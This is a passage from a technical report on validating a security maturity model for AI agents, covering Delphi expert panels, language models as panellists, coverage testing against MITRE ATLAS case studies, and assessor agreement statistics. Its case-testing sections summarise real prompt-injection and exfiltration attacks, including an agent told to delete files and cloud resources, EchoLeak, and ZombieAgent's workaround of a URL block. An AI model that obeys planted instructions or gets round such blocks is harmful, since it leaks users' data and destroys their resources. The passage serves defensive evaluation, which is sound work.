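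*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier systematic review which found that most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for consensus, although the majority concluded that consensus had been reached. Organisers who choose a criterion after seeing the ratings can usually find one that their preferred controls pass.

### Rankings and Kendall's W

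Experts often call nearly every control important, which doesn't help a developer decide what to require first. In a ranking-type Delphi, they put the controls in order instead. Kendall's W measures how well their orders agree, from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). If *m* experts rank *n* controls without ties, the formula is:

W = 12 × *S* ÷ [*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*)]

To find *S*, add up the ranks each control received, subtract the average of these sums from each sum, square the differences and add them. In this invented example, five experts rank four controls for the email agent, with 1 as the most urgent:

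| Control | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before customer data goes out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| List of permitted recipients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Separate account with limited access | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Check on what the agent stores in memory | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |

The average sum is 12.5, so *S* is 42.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 + 30.25, or 81. *W* is then 12 × 81 ÷ (25 × 60), or about 0.65, which indicates fairly strong agreement. The memory check comes last because four experts ranked it last. Expert E, who ranked it second, may be the only one who has dealt with a planted note, so the experts' reasons matter as much for rankings as for ratings.

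W measures only agreement on the order of the controls, so five experts could rank four useless controls identically and get a W of 1. A low W is also ambiguous. W is 0 if half the panel ranks the controls in one order and the other half in exactly the reverse order, but it can also be close to 0 if everyone ranks at random. A split panel probably means that there are two schools of thought, or that the experts have two kinds of organisation in mind, while random rankings suggest that nobody on the panel knows how the controls should be ordered.

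### Agreement and stability

Organisers can stop a study when the experts agree or when their answers hardly change from one round to the next. *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025), a ranking-type study with ten experts, gives minimal change between rounds as the usual reason to stop.

Experts' answers can be stable even when the experts disagree. If six experts rate the approval step at 2 and six rate it at 8, and all twelve repeat their ratings in the next round, another round is unlikely to produce agreement. The organisers should report the split and look for its cause.

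Experts can also reach agreement before their ratings are stable. In the worked example, at least three of the twelve experts must have changed their ratings between the first and second rounds. The statement passes the 75% rule, but a third round could raise agreement further or bring it back below 75%. A rule that at most two experts may change their rating in the final round would require that third round.

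Excluding a statement from later rounds once it passes also favours borderline controls. Yeoh and colleagues had their experts reassess only the factors that had not reached consensus in the previous round. This saves the experts time, but it means reassessment can add factors to the accepted list and not remove any. Including a few borderline passes in the last round would show how many of them pass again.

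### What security researchers have done with the method

The study by Yeoh and colleagues is the closest to a Delphi study of an agent security model, because it led to a maturity framework for zero trust. Twelve senior security professionals took part in three rounds. The researchers drew up a list of candidate factors from first-round interviews lasting 50 to 70 minutes. The experts then rated the factors by email and reassessed the undecided ones. The final list had 43 factors in eight areas, such as identity and data.

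The experts rated how critical each factor was, and Yeoh and colleagues then built a maturity scale from 0 to 5 on the results. The consensus therefore supports the choice of factors, but it doesn't show that an organisation at level 4 is more mature than one at level 3, or that the experts would have drawn the line between those levels in the same place. AI-ZTMM could have the same problem if its developers asked only whether its 41 controls are relevant.

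A larger project used Delphi studies to decide what cybersecurity students should understand. In *Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, Sherman, Oliva and colleagues (2017) recruited 36 experts and ran two studies in parallel, one for a first course and one for graduates. The experts proposed topics, then rated their importance, difficulty and timelessness from 1 to 10 in three rounds. Anyone whose rating fell outside the interquartile range had to justify it in writing, which gave dissenters a chance to persuade the majority.

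The two studies took about eight weeks. The first-course study started with 33 experts and the other with 31, and about 20 in each stayed active throughout. A developer who wants 12 complete sets of answers would therefore probably need to recruit about 20 people.

The organisers also restarted the first-course study because its initial answers were so similar to those for graduates. They asked the experts to concentrate on adversarial thinking, or reasoning about what an attacker might do. All five final concepts concern adversarial thinking. The instruction is probably not the only reason, because the experts had already stressed the subject before the restart. The topics rated highest in the graduate study, which had no such instruction, also involved it.

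All five concepts had a median importance of 9, while their difficulty ranged from 5 to 8. A developer assigning controls to levels should expect the same pattern. Asking whether a control is important will separate the controls less well than asking whether an organisation could implement it without the controls from the level below.

Le recommends Campbell's study as a model for security researchers. Its panel of 20 practitioners spent three rounds on defences against social engineering, in which attackers deceive people instead of breaking into software. In each new round, the practitioners rated a condensed version of their previous answers. The panel finished with three priority problems and a set of countermeasures. Kaewsa-Ard and Utakrit also used three rounds, in which 15 experts developed a strategy for security awareness.

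A faster version of a Delphi study replaces weeks of questionnaires with a call. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, giving experts shared online spreadsheets during the call. The experts could talk to each other but voted anonymously on practices for handling warnings about attacks. They voted unanimously that four of the 21 operational practices were important, feasible and sustainable.

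Only four experts voted, and one had to leave before the last round for an emergency. Some also said during the discussion which anonymous comments were theirs, so the others could guess how they had voted. But the discussion did improve one proposal. The experts were lukewarm about a rule that warnings should expire within a year, and came to prefer a label showing how current a warning is. Votes alone would have shown only weak support for the original rule.

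Organisations can also use the method to agree on their own rating. In *Maturity assessment of KenyaEMR*, staff and partners of a Kenyan health records system voted anonymously on draft scores for 39 parts of the system. If at least 70% accepted a score, they kept it. Otherwise they discussed it and voted again, and the average of the second vote became the "consensus score". The second vote had no agreement threshold, so if half the group had rated a part 1 and half had rated it 5, its consensus score would have been 3.

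### No Delphi study yet for agent security models

No Delphi study of a maturity model for AI or agent security appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Developers have relied on other kinds of expert input, or on none. Mogull says the Cloud Security Alliance's model took over a year of research and several months of writing and revising with specialists. AI-ZTMM drew on monthly meetings, while Naik and colleagues set the thresholds in AgentStripes themselves. In *The Cognitive City Cybersecurity Readiness Index (C3RI)*, Alshareef, Niazi and colleagues (2026) had ten specialists review a model of 117 practices for cities that rely on AI.

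Existing Delphi studies of AI cover related subjects. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm to society but did not ask for ratings of controls. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round Policy Delphi on AI regulation with 29 European experts. A Policy Delphi looks for the points on which experts disagree most. It could suit agent security too, since an industrial plant and an insurance office may have good reasons to want the same control at different levels.

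A first study could cover only the nine AI-ZTMM controls that have no counterpart in CISA's model, because their levels are based on the least experience. Testing each control at the three levels above Traditional would take 27 statements, which an expert could probably rate and comment on in an afternoon.

### Criticisms and replies

RAND, which developed Delphi, also published one of the harshest assessments of it. Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment* concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and called for rigorous questionnaires and experiments to replace it. This criticism is fair for studies with vague questions and hand-picked experts. But a better questionnaire would still collect opinions, and nobody can yet run an experiment on most of the questions that a new maturity model raises. The criticism is therefore a better reason to run Delphi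 studies carefully than to avoid them.

A more specific objection is that the feedback pressures experts to conform. An expert who disagrees with the median has to write a justification, which they can avoid by moving their rating towards it. Anonymity removes the fear of contradicting a superior but not this extra work. Saeri and colleagues reply that seeing other people's reasons lets experts learn from each other and resolves disagreements caused by misread definitions.

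Organisers can check whether experts converged because of new arguments or pressure to conform. They can require everyone to give reasons, including experts whose answers were in the middle, and count how many of those who changed their answers mention an argument that was new to them. If the panel is large enough, they can also send half the experts only the reasons and the other half only the statistics. If the half that saw only statistics converges just as much, pressure to conform is the more likely explanation.

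Once the experts have seen each other's answers, their ratings are no longer independent, so a confidence interval calculated from the final round will be too narrow. The first rating round is a better basis for the interval. In the example, seven of the twelve experts supported the approval step in that round, which gives a 95% interval from 32% to 81% by the formula used for expert panels.

The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is harder to answer, because there is no theoretical basis for treating 75% agreement as enough. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents manipulation but doesn't make the number less arbitrary. Saeri and colleagues handle this well by treating their threshold as a reference level for comparison. They report which risks experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and warn that slightly different wording could move individual risks across that level.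 A developer can likewise publish all the ratings and mark the controls whose result would change at a threshold of 70% or 80%.

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises percentage thresholds for hiding the conditions experts attach to their answers. It proposes four grades of consensus: strong, conditional, operational and divergent. The approval step would probably reach conditional consensus, because the experts want it only for replies that contain customer data. For a maturity model, that result is more useful than a simple pass because the condition belongs in the text of the control.

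The most serious objection to using a Delphi study for agent security is that experts can share the same ignorance. A panel that finished in June 2026, just before the four new attacks of that July, could have agreed unanimously that a control was unnecessary because no member had seen the attack it would stop. More rounds can't add knowledge that nobody on the panel has. Recruiting people who attack agents for a living helps a little, as does printing the date of the last round next to every result. But Le is right that a Delphi study shows only what experts agree on, and that researchers often mistakenly present agreement as proof that the measures work.

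### What to report

Researchers have proposed several reporting standards, but *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* says that none is widely adopted yet. CREDES originated in palliative care research. DELPHISTAR is for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences, and ACCORD is for any consensus method in biomedicine. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* aims to give readers enough information to judge how robust a recommendation is. None of these standards was written for security, but most of what they ask for applies to any panel.

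DELPHISTAR was itself developed through a Delphi study. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* reports that the developers invited 1,072 people who had published Delphi studies, and that 91 of them (about 8%) completed the first round. The final standard contains the items that at least 75% of respondents rated 6 or 7 out of 7. Even specialists in the method had to accept a low response rate and choose a conventional threshold, but they reported both.

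Le's checklist for security studies includes how the study defined an expert, the panel's size and its losses in each round, the stopping rule, and the statistic used to decide on consensus. A developer could report all of these in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "We invited 30 people who had run or attacked AI agents for at least six months. Twenty answered the open round, 14 the first rating round, and 12 the second. We decided beforehand to stop after two rating rounds and to require 75% of ratings at 7 or above. Of 40 controls, 29 passed. The two experts who left after the first rating round had rated 6 of those 29 below 5."

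### Language models as panellists

Experts respond slowly and are hard to retain, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Pantanowitz and colleagues repeated a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology, in which 24 human experts had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 each question five times, at three temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are. Every combination of model and temperature reached consensus on more questions than the human experts did.

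The agreement among the five runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model at a temperature of 0 gives nearly the same answer each time. Pantanowitz and colleagues say that the runs are samples from one model's output and should not be read as independent expert opinions. The rounds of a Delphi study let experts respond to each other's reasons, but the five runs took place at the same time, so none could respond to the others. The team collected these answers in 2024. Newer models have far more knowledge, but five runs of a newer model would still be samples from one model.

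Agreement with the human experts rose with temperature. A developer should not treat a high rate of consensus among models as a sign of quality, because settings that make a model's answers more consistent can also move them away from the experts' answers.

Earlier tests showed other problems. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models as panellists to estimate risks, cites a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues. In that study, models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings but were too positive. In a maturity model study, this bias would lead the panel to approve weak controls. According to Pantanowitz and colleagues, Mueller's team also tried to simulate individual experts who might miss later rounds, but failed. Organisers should report dropouts and not replace the missing answers with simulated ones.

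The prompt can also remove the independence that anonymity is meant to protect. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) tests models on a survey about AI in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks. One of its prompts tells a model to imagine that it is a whole population of experts and to number their answers. When a model writes all the answers in one response, earlier answers can influence later ones. The human comparison group had six professionals, which is too few to show how widely real experts differ.

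*PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) proposes synthetic panels for setting weights when no data exist to check them against. Setting a maturity model's severity weights this way would be quick and repeatable, but without data nobody could tell whether the weights were right. Language models trained on the same OWASP documents would also probably repeat OWASP's priorities. Human experts have read those documents too, but some can also draw on their experience of recovering from attacks.

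Models are more useful for the clerical work. Saeri and colleagues used them to help summarise the experts' written comments, then checked the results themselves. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* examines a similar task, rewording the statements between rounds. A developer could also have a model answer the draft questionnaire before any expert sees it. If the model's explanations show that it interpreted "approval" as approval by another agent, a tired expert might do the same, and the wording is still easy to fix.

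## Testing the controls against recorded attacks

Case testing checks a maturity model against attacks that someone has carried out and written up, so it can include attacks that a panel's members don't know about and wouldn't imagine. Two people go through each attack stage by stage and check whether the model has a relevant control. The coverage figure is the share of stages that have one.

### The ATLAS case base

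Mok and colleagues tested AI-ZTMM on cases from ATLAS, an attack catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) has 68 case studies. Each describes an attack as a sequence of steps. Every step has a technique, which is what the attacker did, and one of 16 tactics, which is what the attacker was trying to achieve. For example, hiding instructions in an email is a prompt injection technique, and its tactic may be Execution. MITRE also labels each case as an incident or an exercise. In most exercises, researchers attacked a system to show that the attack was possible.

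The case base changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that a project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike helped add more than 20 case studies. A coverage figure therefore needs to include the date of the case base.

### How to run the test

1. Choose a case base, record its version, and write rules for which cases to include.
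2. Split each case into stages. ATLAS has already done this.
3. Set aside the stages that no defender could control, such as an attacker writing a prompt at home.
4. Define what counts as "addressed", "partially addressed" and "not addressed".
5. Have two people code every remaining stage separately, noting the control they have in mind and their reason.
6. Measure how far they agree before they talk to each other.
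7. Have them settle their differences, and publish the results from before and after.

The definitions in step 4 require the most judgement. Mok and colleagues call a stage addressed if at least one control directly targets the mechanism the attacker exploited. They call it partially addressed if a control only restricts a precondition or channel specific to that stage. Generic controls, which would apply unchanged to unrelated systems or attacks, do not count.

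Suppose the stage is "the email agent follows instructions hidden in a message". A control that stops the agent from treating outside text as instructions addresses it. A rule that the agent reads only messages from existing customers partially addresses it, because fewer people can reach the agent but a hostile message could still come from a customer's account. A password policy for staff does not address it.

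### The Amazon Q attack, stage by stage

In July 2025 an attacker planted destructive instructions in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with about 960,000 installs as an editor extension. MITRE divides the attack into seven steps. The table uses the study's rules to sort them into band A (the attacker's preparation), band B (the outcome of an action) and band C (everything that coders assess). The last column comes from Mok and colleagues' analysis of the incident, which divides it slightly differently.

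| Step | Tactic | Band | Relevant controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker writes a prompt telling an agent to delete files and cloud resources | Resource Development | A | Not assessed |
| 2. The attacker obtains an access token with excessive permissions | Credential Access | C | Ordinary credential controls in CISA's model |
| 3. The attacker adds code to the extension, and Amazon includes it in an official release | Initial Access | C | Checks on the origin and integrity of AI software |
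| 4. Users install the release | Execution | C | None listed separately |
| 5. The code starts an agent that may use every tool without asking anyone | Execution | C | Limits on autonomy, approval of risky actions |
| 6. The agent receives the destructive prompt | Execution | C | Prompt injection defences, a check that each action fits the task |
| 7. The agent deletes files and cloud resources | Impact | B or C | Approval of risky actions, auditing, automatic blocking |

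Step 7 could go in either band. Its tactic suggests an outcome, but MITRE describes the agent using its tools to delete things, an action that an approval step could block.

The last steps were also planned but never carried out. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that the attacker submitted the code through a pull request, the usual way for outsiders to propose changes. Amazon shipped the code, but a syntax error kept it from running. Case testing still counts the planned steps, which is reasonable because another attacker may write code that runs.

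The users escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake. Step 3 counts as addressed because AI-ZTMM includes verifying where AI software comes from. But this release did come from Amazon, so a company that checked only its origin would have accepted it.

Mok and colleagues also analyse SesameOp, a backdoor that passed commands and stolen data through an OpenAI service. This case shows that AI-ZTMM does not cover an ordinary break-in to a company's computers, and that a list of approved destinations can't stop traffic to a legitimate AI provider.

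### What the AI-ZTMM study found

Mok and colleagues took their sample from ATLAS on 30 June 2026, when it had 63 cases. They kept the 38 in which attackers targeted or abused a language model, another generative model or an agent. They dropped cases about older technology such as image recognition, and supply chain cases with no connection to an agent.

The 38 cases had 326 stages. Of these, 81 were the attacker's preparation and 34 were outcomes, which left 211 to code. The coders assessed AI-ZTMM and the CISA model it extends.

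| Assessment | Stages | Addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's model | 211 | 78 (37.0%) | 7 | 126 (59.7%) |
| AI-ZTMM, on the stages CISA's model does not address | 126 | 95 (75.4%) | 5 | 26 |
| AI-ZTMM, on all stages | 211 | 136 (64.5%) | 9 | 66 |
| Both models together | 211 | 178 (84.4%) | 7 | 26 (12.3%) |

Most of the gaps in CISA's model are to be expected, because it was written for people and devices. The most common were prompt injection (25 stages), attackers making an agent use its tools (15), and hostile prompts arriving through public-facing applications (11). AI-ZTMM has gaps in conventional security, such as stolen accounts, because it leaves those to CISA's model. An organisation that adopted AI-ZTMM alone would have a relevant control for only 64.5% of the stages.

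Neither model addressed these 26 stages:

- Ordinary use of a public AI product or interface (11).
- Learning about a system by watching its answers over and over (6).
- General exploration of the system's environment (2).
- Poisoning of training data or its supply chain (2).
- Five others, involving copying a model's abilities, manipulating citations, or activity on an AI service that the organisation doesn't control.

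Many of these stages would be hard for any organisation to prevent. An attacker who emails the agent while posing as a customer and studies the replies looks just like a real one. But the training data stages show a limit in scope, and a company that trains its own models would need further guidance.

### Cohen's kappa

Two coders will sometimes agree by chance, especially if most stages get the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

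Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here are invented results for 100 stages:

| | Coder B: addressed | Coder B: partially | Coder B: not addressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: addressed** | 50 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| **Coder A: partially** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not addressed** | 6 | 2 | 22 | 30 |
| **Total** | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

The coders agree on 50 + 4 + 22 stages, or 76%. Each calls 60% of stages "addressed", so if they assigned verdicts at random at those rates, both would say "addressed" for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the stages. Adding 1% for "partially" and 9% for "not addressed" gives a chance agreement of 46%. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46), or 0.56.

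This version counts all disagreements equally, although "addressed" against "partially addressed" is a smaller disagreement than "addressed" against "not addressed". Mok and colleagues used linearly weighted kappa, which gives half credit to verdicts one step apart. In the example, 12 stages get half credit, so observed agreement rises to 82%. The weighting also raises chance agreement to 55%, so weighted kappa is 0.27 ÷ 0.45, or 0.60.

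Before any discussion, the study's coders agreed on 84.4% of stages for AI-ZTMM, with a weighted kappa of 0.660, and on 89.6% for CISA's model, with a weighted kappa of 0.852. A widely used scale calls these values "substantial" and "almost perfect". (The 84.4% agreement matches the combined coverage only by coincidence.)

The two kappas differ by much more than the two percentages, probably because of the weighting. The coders disagreed on 33 stages for AI-ZTMM and 22 for CISA's model. If each coder used the three verdicts about as often as they appear in the final results, a kappa of 0.660 means about 31 of the 33 disagreements were between "addressed" and "not addressed". For CISA's model, the same calculation gives about 8 of 22.

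For 31 of the 211 stages, roughly one in seven, one coder thought AI-ZTMM had a control aimed at the attack and the other thought it had nothing relevant. The coders settled these cases by comparing their written reasons. If they settled all 31 as "addressed", counting only the stages that both coders credited at the start would lower AI-ZTMM's total from 136 to 105, or 50% of all stages. The true effect is probably smaller, but a developer can remove the doubt by publishing this stricter total beside the final one.

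### What the percentage is a percentage of

The 84.4% is easy to misquote as "covers 84% of attacks". It refers to stages, and only to stages that the rules kept in.

| Denominator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stages the coders assessed | 178 ÷ 211 | 84% |
| The same, plus outcomes | 178 ÷ 245 | 73% |
| All stages in the 38 cases | 178 ÷ 326 | 55% |

The lower figures are not more accurate, since they count uncoded stages as failures. Leaving out the attacker's preparation is fair, because no control at the email company can stop a stranger from registering a web address. Leaving out outcomes is more debatable, as the last step of the Amazon Q attack shows. Mok and colleagues sorted the stages by tactic under rules they had set beforehand, which makes it hard to drop awkward stages selectively. They also published the number in each band, so readers can recalculate the figure.

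The 84% also depends on which cases were included. Mok and colleagues excluded supply chain cases limited to general machine learning infrastructure or model repositories, explaining that AI-ZTMM's supply chain controls apply only to components of agents. That limit is sensible, but it also removes attacks that the model was likely to miss. The 84% therefore does not measure the risk a company takes when it downloads models from public repositories.

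### Counting the same attack several times

The 211 stages amount to fewer than 211 separate tests. Stages in one case involve the same product and attacker, so a control relevant to one is often relevant to the next. Cases can also resemble each other. In 2023 the security blog Embrace the Red reported an attack that made ChatGPT leak a conversation by displaying an image whose web address contained the conversation's text. It later reported that the same attack worked on Google's Bard. ATLAS lists these as two cases, so a maturity model with a control for this attack gets credit in both.

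Four other cases all involve one product, the personal AI assistant OpenClaw, and date from a ten-day period in early 2026. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped the OpenClaw incidents to find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. A validator could report coverage of chokepoints separately, because one control there may matter more than several elsewhere.

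Long write-ups also count for more than short ones. MITRE divides an attack through a poisoned OpenClaw add-on into 12 steps and an attack on Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building agents, into 6.

Suppose a maturity model covers 9 of the 10 stages in one attack and neither of the 2 stages in another. It covers 75% of the stages overall but none of the second attack. Publishing results for each attack would reveal this.

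Dependence also makes the result less certain than the number of stages suggests. A common correction is the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (average stages per case − 1) × correlation within cases

The study averages 5.55 coded stages per case. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between stages in the same case, the design effect is 1.91, so the 211 stages provide about as much information as 110 independent ones. This widens the 95% margin of error around the 84.4% coverage figure from about 5 percentage points to about 7. Someone with the full data can avoid assuming a correlation by repeatedly drawing 38 whole cases at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating coverage each time, for a few thousand draws. Neither calculation corrects for how cases get into ATLAS.

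### Vague controls and decoys

A vaguely worded control can seem relevant to almost any attack. "Monitor agents for unusual behaviour" applies to most stages of most attacks, but it would not clearly have stopped postmark-mcp, the malicious package that copied every email to its author. "Block hidden copies of outgoing email to unapproved addresses" clearly would have, even though it applies to very few attack stages. A developer can therefore improve coverage by making the controls vaguer, which makes the model worse.

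Mok and colleagues' rule against generic controls is meant to prevent this, but coders still have to decide what is generic. Mok and colleagues' detailed analyses of the Amazon Q, postmark-mcp and SesameOp incidents all include AI-ZTMM's control for auditing actions and detecting unusual ones. Those analyses don't count toward the percentages, and Mok and colleagues note that the main SesameOp technique fails the stricter rule they use for the count, so the result depends on how strict the coding is.

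One remedy is to have coders write what the control would have done, for example "it would have blocked the copy to the attacker's address". If a coder can only write "it would have improved oversight", the control does not address that stage.

A developer can also use decoys to measure how generous the coders are, as in an expert panel. Before coding starts, someone else adds a few false controls to the list. Some should be irrelevant, such as an annual AI innovation report, and some relevant but empty, such as "maintain appropriate oversight of agents". The coders know that the list contains decoys but not which controls are decoys. A coder makes a mistake each time they mark a stage as addressed because of a decoy.

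Even a low error rate can inflate coverage in a model with many controls, because each control is another chance for a false credit. Suppose coders wrongly credit each decoy for 2 of the 211 stages. If they made errors at the same rate for AI-ZTMM's 41 controls, and the errors fell at random, 1 − (209 ÷ 211)⁴¹, or about 32%, of stages would have at least one false credit. Many of those stages would also have a control that deserved the credit, so coverage would be overstated by less than 32 percentage points.

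The coders in the AI-ZTMM study marked 126 stages as unaddressed by CISA's model, so they didn't credit everything. A future study could check whether they were equally strict with both models by mixing the two sets of controls and removing the labels.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

ATLAS contains only attacks that someone noticed or demonstrated, and then described. The 57 cases that MITRE numbers from 6 to 62 consist of 16 incidents and 41 exercises. All five cases added in July 2026 are also exercises. Researchers choose targets they can reach and that readers will recognise, and they rarely publish failed attacks.

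Controls may cover a larger share of recorded attacks than of all attacks. Attackers try to stay hidden, and the attacks that existing controls miss are the most likely to go unrecorded. The group behind SesameOp had been inside its victim's systems for several months before Microsoft found the backdoor.

Baek and colleagues reviewed 22 studies that attacked agents and released their materials. The attacks mostly targeted reasoning, memory and tools, usually in a single agent. The studies included less on attacks that persist over long periods or spread through complex groups of agents. If ATLAS has a similar bias, the AI-ZTMM study tests the controls on prompts and tools better than it tests those on messages between agents.

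A validator can partly account for this by reporting incidents and exercises separately. ATLAS also labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, so the validator could report a separate figure for techniques that criminals already use.

### How independent the cases are

Despite these limits, recorded attacks are a stronger test than the desk check, which AI-ZTMM was almost certain to pass. Mok and colleagues argue that testing against ATLAS avoids circularity because they did not use it to build the model. They cite CISA guidance and a US Department of Homeland Security report as support for the relevance of ATLAS.

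This argument is mostly right. The study could have shown that the model performed poorly, and it did find 26 stages that neither model addressed. But OWASP and MITRE describe the same small field, and both draw on real incidents. The Amazon Q and postmark-mcp attacks were also public months before AI-ZTMM's experts first met in January 2026. The developers may have had some of the attacks in ATLAS in mind while writing the controls, even if they never consulted it. Cases dated after the model was finalized would be a cleaner test.

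### Coverage is not effectiveness

Mok and colleagues count a stage as addressed if AI-ZTMM has a relevant criterion. As they acknowledge, the main limit of their study is that this does not show whether an organisation has put the control in place or whether the control would prevent the attack.

Suppose a company has installed 70% of the controls that matter for the addressed stages, and each works 60% of the time (both figures are invented). With 84% coverage, the company is then protected at about 35% of stages (0.84 × 0.7 × 0.6). An attack usually has to get through several stages, so the chance of stopping it at at least one of them may be higher than 35%, but how much higher can't be calculated from the coverage figure.

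ATLAS itself has several cases in which a relevant control was in place and failed:

- In EchoLeak, researchers sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot later retrieved the message and leaked company data, although the user never opened it. The attack got past prompt injection defences, the removal of suspicious links, and limits on which outside sites could receive data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.
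- OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building web addresses that could carry stolen data. In ZombieAgent, researchers gave it a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character, and had it spell out the data by opening them in turn.
- In the attack through the poisoned OpenClaw add-on, a coding agent asked its user to approve a command. The command contacted an address that looked like the add-on store's own, so the user agreed.

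If a model requires these defences, a coder could reasonably mark it as addressing the main stages of all three attacks, even though the email company could have all of these defences and still lose its customer list.

The coverage figure also describes the whole model rather than any one level. Mok and colleagues note that the controls most useful against SesameOp appear only at AI-ZTMM's higher levels, so a company at the Initial level would not have them. Coders could record the lowest level that requires each relevant control, which would let the developer publish a figure for each level. If Advanced and Optimal had almost the same coverage, the developer would need another reason for separating them.

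Someone has to attack a control to find out whether it works. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that replay prompt injection against company chatbots, with a choice of language model. MITRE plans to release the scripts publicly. A security team could use tools like these to test its own agent against a stage that the coders marked as addressed and see what the agent does.

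## Measuring whether assessors reach the same level

The two coders in the AI-ZTMM study worked from a complete text. Assessors have a harder job because they have to find evidence in a live company or a released agent, rate dozens of controls and combine the ratings into one level. Most users see only that level, so a study that measures agreement only on the ratings hasn't tested the result they rely on.

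### How 38 matching ratings can give two levels

Suppose two assessors rate the email agent under the AgentStripes rules. The developer has supplied runs that appear to show all five safety behaviours. The assessors give the same rating to 38 of the 40 controls.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition of a successful run | 1 | 2 |
| Untrusted input kept separate from instructions | 2 | 1 |
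| The other 38 controls | Same as B | Same as A |
| Score | 53 | 52 |
| Level the score is high enough for | 4 | 4 |
| Highest level the gates allow | 4 | 1 |
| Final level | 4 | 1 |

Assessor B noticed that the agent keeps message text separate from its instructions but pastes attachment text directly into them. Assessor A missed this because the developer's runs included hidden attacks only in messages.

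These assessors agree very well by the usual measures. They match on 95% of the ratings, and Cohen's kappa is 0.92 if each gave one 0, seven 1s, twenty 2s and twelve 3s. The disputed safety control changes the score by only about one point, but it lowers the result by three levels because it belongs to a gate.

AgentStripes has nine gate controls. If two assessors agree 95% of the time on whether an agent passes each control, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all nine only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). The levels they assign may match more often than that, because even when they disagree on one control, another that both mark as failed can limit the agent to the same level.

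Assessors can also reach the same level while disagreeing on many individual ratings. Naik and colleagues had two panels of language models judge the same files for eight agents. The panels differed on 42 of 318 controls but agreed on the level of all eight agents.

### Changing one thing at a time

A reliability study should start by giving different assessors the same evidence. *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes a procedure that still works well. The study tested a draft international standard for rating software processes.

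1. Split the assessment team into two groups that both meet the minimum requirements for training and experience.
2. Have both groups attend the same interviews and inspect the same documents.
3. If the evidence is too thin, collect more and show it to both groups.
4. Have each group rate everything separately, with no discussion beforehand.
5. Record the ratings, then let the groups meet and settle on a final result.

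For an agent, step 2 means giving both groups the same release, files and run logs.

In the next comparison, each assessor collects their own evidence, as they would in a real assessment. Simon and colleagues call this kind of agreement "interassessment" agreement, and they did not measure it. Interviewing the same people twice would have cost much more, and staff might have learned from the first interview what to say in the second. A released agent is easier to study in this respect, since reading its code doesn't change it.

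This comparison matters because assessors differ widely in how much evidence they check. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (Therrien and Hastings, 2026) surveyed 17 certified assessors for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US government uses for defence contractors. The survey described an organisation with 200 users at four locations and asked what share of accounts or systems the assessors would check to confirm its access controls. Answers ranged from 1–3% to 95–100%, though several assessors suggested 10–20% and others declined to name a flat percentage.

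Suppose 10 of the 200 accounts break the rules. An assessor who checks 4 accounts at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one, and an assessor who checks 40 has a 90% chance. They could easily reach opposite verdicts even if they agree about every account they both checked.

The last comparison is between different types of assessor, such as the developer's staff and outsiders, or people and language models. In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith (1997) used data on 15 software processes, each rated by two assessors. Agreement fell below the researchers' minimum on six processes. In three of these, the cause was systematic bias, meaning that either the internal or the external assessor tended to give higher ratings than the other.

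A single agreement figure can't show whether one assessor tends to rate higher than the other, so the study should also count how often each gives the higher rating. If an internal assessor does so in 11 of 12 disagreements, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin would give at least 11 heads in 12 tosses only about 0.3% of the time. Training both assessors on the same examples might fix this bias, but it would help less when a vague criterion causes disagreements in both directions.

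### What studies of assessors have found

The closest evidence on human assessors comes from software processes and from ratings of threats to AI agents.

| Study | What the assessors rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | 40 instances of software processes, two assessors | Weighted kappa 0.60 to 0.86 for ratings, 0.70 for the level |
| *Beyond the Mandate* | Severity of threats to AI agents that make payments, eight raters | 92.3% identical for each pair of raters |

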